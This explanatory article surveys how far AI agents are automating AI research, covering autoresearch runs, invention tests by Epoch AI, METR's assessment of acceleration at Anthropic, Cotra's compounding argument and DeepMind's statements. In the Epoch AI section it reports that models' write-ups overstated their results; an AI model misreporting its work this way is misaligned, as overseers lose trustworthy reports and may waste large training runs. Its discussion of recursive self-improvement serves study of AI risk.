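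A single early idea accounted for about 80% of the total improvement on CIFAR-10, and dozens of later experiments achieved little. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of this to the rule that the agent keeps a change only if it helps immediately, which autoresearch also uses. Suppose the current loss is 1.00. Change A alone would raise it to 1.01 and change B alone would raise it to 1.02, but together they would lower it to 0.95. The agent would try and undo each change separately and never test them together. An evolutionary search is less likely to miss the combination because its population can keep a slightly worse network with A for a while.

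The agent also became more cautious after a bold idea had failed, and it kept returning to papers it already knew. Progress resumed when the researchers let it search the scientific literature. They changed other parts of its instructions at the same time, so the literature search may not be the only reason.

Safdar and Saadeldin published a full list of their interventions, which few such studies do. The agent chose every experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the results. People set the research question, noticed when progress had stalled, told the agent to prefer structural changes over tuning, and decided when to move to harder data. Before the last phase they gave it five example research directions, and it tried versions of all five. This is one run of one agent, but it shows how easily a list of human suggestions can become the agent's research programme. Meta's engineers similarly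 steered their agents from work on the optimizer towards architecture.

### Tests of invention

An agent can rediscover SwiGLU or improve a record by 2% without a new idea. To test whether an agent can produce new ideas, researchers need a problem whose answer they know but the agent doesn't.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran such a test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked language models to develop a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. The models could run experiments, at a cost of thousands of dollars, and Epoch AI measured how much of the human method's gain they achieved:

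share of gain = (agent's result − baseline) / (human method's result − baseline).

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, the two models would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2, respectively.

The models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Reading such reports is much quicker than repeating the experiments, but a laboratory that relied on the reports could use large training runs on methods that barely work. Meta had a related problem with agents that recommended a candidate after a single training run.

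Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but still did not fully solve the task. Both models already knew of the human method and only had to recognise that it applied and get it to work, so their results do not measure invention. The results do suggest that putting a known idea into practice is still hard, as it was for the agents that tried to reproduce the speedrun records in 2025.

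Tests like this go out of date quickly. Once a method is public, later models will probably learn about it in training, so each new generation must be tested on a newer one. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by using two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results for both.

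Expert judgement is a harder standard to meet than a score. Autoresearch needs a single number that falls when the model improves, while an open-ended question also requires the agent to decide what to measure, which comparisons are fair and what the results mean. The agents in this study could do the programming, but their work did not convince the people who knew the problem best. Researchers may, however, be strict about an approach that differs from theirs.

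Both tests are too small to give a success rate. Agents that could satisfy the original researchers half the time would still fail both questions in a quarter of two-question studies. Epoch AI's test covers a single method, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 might disappear with another.

The models are also changing faster than researchers can test them. In about a year, agents went from recovering less than half of the human speed-ups to setting their own records, and the evaluator METR has measured fast improvement on other research tasks. Most of these tasks have a clear score, so the results do not show how quickly agents are getting better at invention. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat tests like these on successive models, each time with ideas the models could not already know.

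## How much of model-building the leading laboratories have automated

Projects such as autoresearch let agents experiment on small models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use agents to build the next versions of their largest models, but they publish only a few summary figures about this work. The figures are easy to confuse because they answer four different questions:

1. How much of the code does AI write?
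2. How many tasks do agents finish without help?
3. How much faster do researchers get results?
4. How much faster do new models improve?

A high figure for one question does not imply a high figure for the next. If an engineer has to rewrite five lines of an agent's 100-line change, AI has written 95% of the code but has not finished the task alone. If agents finish every coding task but researchers spend most of the week choosing experiments and waiting for training jobs, research speeds up only a little. Model progress may speed up less than research does, because it also depends on the size of the training run and because improvements get harder to find. Models can also improve faster without any help from AI, for instance when a company buys more chips.

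### OpenAI's task figures

OpenAI has published results for the second question. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

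Success rates on single tasks overstate how far agents would get on a longer project. If a project consists of four such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would finish it unaided only 4.5% of the time. A person can step in after a failure, so agents may still save a lot of time on the other projects.

Agents also use computing power that could go to experiments. Udinmwen puts top researchers' coding-agent bills at up to $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million over 250 working days. None of these figures shows whether OpenAI's models are improving faster than before.

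### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of the evaluator METR (2026) estimated what this implies for the speed of research. One of his models uses a standard formula from economics, called Cobb–Douglas:

research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

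Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is 0.5, eight times as much code and the same amount of other work give 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. In all of Kwa's models, the speed-up from coding agents alone is above 2. The models assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

In a stricter model, every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work, so the other work becomes a bottleneck. If each used to take half of a researcher's time, instant coding could at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code doesn't fit this model unless much of the new code is padding or serves projects that nobody would have bothered with before. One reader of Kwa's article similarly reported that teams can test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as they used to. Kwa notes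 that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

In its survey, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed of tasks and the value of the work, because speed can rise more than value if people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to make ten charts in an hour instead of a day, but would have made only two without it. The researcher saved only the time those two charts would have taken, minus the hour.

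Direct measurement is difficult too. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but considers its follow-up data very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably measure the hours of people who ran several agents at once. Staff members' own estimates are a poor substitute. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such effects.

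### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the fourth question, how fast the models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on training, computing power, staffing and AI use, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of the company's models for the work.

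The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, for example, a ratio of 1.9 means that it now rises by 19. The ratio depends on which models the analysis includes:

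| Analysis | Current pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The first figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He points out that data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models make this explanation hard to defend, but outsiders cannot test them. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier figures being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

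Considering all the evidence, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the company as developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits the limit to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work.

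#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the first part of it, in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one.

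Readers cannot check this attribution, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold details that could help other developers move faster.

Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a hint that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. METR is more cautious, writing that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine them. Still, METR does not seem to have set out to find a large speed-up. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

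### What a doubling implies about researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold if it has doubled the pace of progress. Her argument starts from this formula:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

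A compute multiplier is an improvement to an algorithm or architecture that gives the same result with less computation. If a new optimizer halves the compute needed, its multiplier is 2. Progress depends on the product of training compute and these multipliers, so their growth rates add. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. To double that to four while training compute still contributes one, multipliers have to contribute three, which means growing three times as fast as before. If multipliers started out contributing twice as much as compute, they would have to grow 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

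Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so making discovery 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about 10 times. Anthropic staff have informally reported about 12, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

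The result is sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same example requires 2.8 units instead of four. Multipliers would have to contribute 1.8, and labour would have to grow by 1.8², or about 3.2 times, before allowing for harder problems. This 3.2 is close to the 2.8 that Kwa's formula gives for coding alone. A small difference in the index therefore changes the implied speed-up of researchers from ten times to three.

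### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing AI research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

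In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of Anthropic's report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

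METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models. Cotra had concluded from METR's report four days earlier that the company had already met it.

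The policy treats observed and expected progress alike, so this disagreement does not change whether the threshold applies, but it does affect how to read the announcement, which is partly a forecast. METR's figures are consistent with both views, since the main estimate is just under 2 and its interval extends well above and below it.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's own assessment in October reached a different result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI research had not accelerated significantly from end to end, and that some parts of the work had been automated with people still involved.

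In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress and faster launches (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Days earlier, Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, had reported that Kavukcuoglu told a company podcast that recursive self-improvement was still some way off. He also said on the podcast that agents control part of the laboratory's computing power and use it to plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini.

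In the podcast, Kavukcuoglu may have used the term to mean a process that runs without people, whereas the interview concerned AI that assists them. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim in the interview that the loop runs on its own.

The interview is harder to reconcile with October's finding of no significant acceleration. AI could be a major factor in progress without changing the pace, if improvements are getting harder to find and AI makes up the difference. Progress may also have sped up after the October report. The launch schedule is weak evidence about capability, because a company can release more versions without improving its best model any faster. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, each with a different balance of speed and depth. A new assessment by Google would help decide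 between the two explanations.

Google's and METR's results concern different companies, so they do not contradict each other. But Google assessed itself, while METR's assessment used outside staff who could question Anthropic's interpretation of its own data.

### What is public about architecture search

None of these figures measures how often an algorithm or agent chose the architecture of a leading model. Faisal lists architecture design among the jobs in which AI now helps researchers, but does so while explaining recursive self-improvement, not while quoting Kavukcuoglu. In Schock's account of the podcast, each Gemini generation is a one-off, built by hand without a ready-made scheme. People could build a model this way and still use automated search for some of its parts, as Google did with its MobileNets.

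The best-documented automated improvement to Gemini's training is AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, which did not change the architecture. At Anthropic, the nearest public concept is the compute multiplier, which does not distinguish architectural improvements from others. If a company reports that its methods have become three times as efficient, the gain could come from a new attention layer with a multiplier of 1.5 and a new optimizer with a multiplier of 2, or from two changes to the optimizer alone.

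When a laboratory keeps the existence of a search confidential, outsiders also cannot tell whether it failed. For published searches, they can check how many candidates the researchers tried, how strong the baseline was and whether random search would have done as well. Such checks showed that several early NAS methods had contributed little.

The companies also have commercial reasons to emphasise some facts and withhold others. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's securities filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Such a company has reason to tell investors that automation is advancing while keeping its methods from competitors.

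### Whether the speed-up will compound

Cotra is more concerned that the acceleration could compound, as better models speed up the research that produces still better ones. Suppose progress that used to take a year now takes six months, and each such step doubles the pace again. The next steps take three months, six weeks and three weeks, and the total never exceeds twelve months, however many steps follow. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

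The example assumes that each step doubles the pace. If every step makes researchers twice as productive but also makes the next improvement twice as hard to find, each step takes six months and progress stays at its present speed. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress further. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

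Open-ended work could also hold the process back, because only part of AI research has results that are easy to check. Agents can measure whether a kernel runs faster or a small model reaches a lower loss. It is much harder to check whether a question is worth a large training run. In Epoch AI's test, agents recovered little of the gain from a training method they had not seen. METR's index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so it does not directly measure progress in open-ended research.

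It does offer an indirect clue, because Anthropic's models improve only as fast as the whole research process allows, including the open-ended parts. If researchers now work ten times as fast, the tasks that AI cannot speed up took at most a tenth of their time before. In that case, either AI already helps with much of the work that is hard to check, or there was never much of it. If researchers work only about three times as fast, those tasks could have taken up to a third of their time. If they did take a third, researchers could not get any faster until AI improved at open-ended work too.
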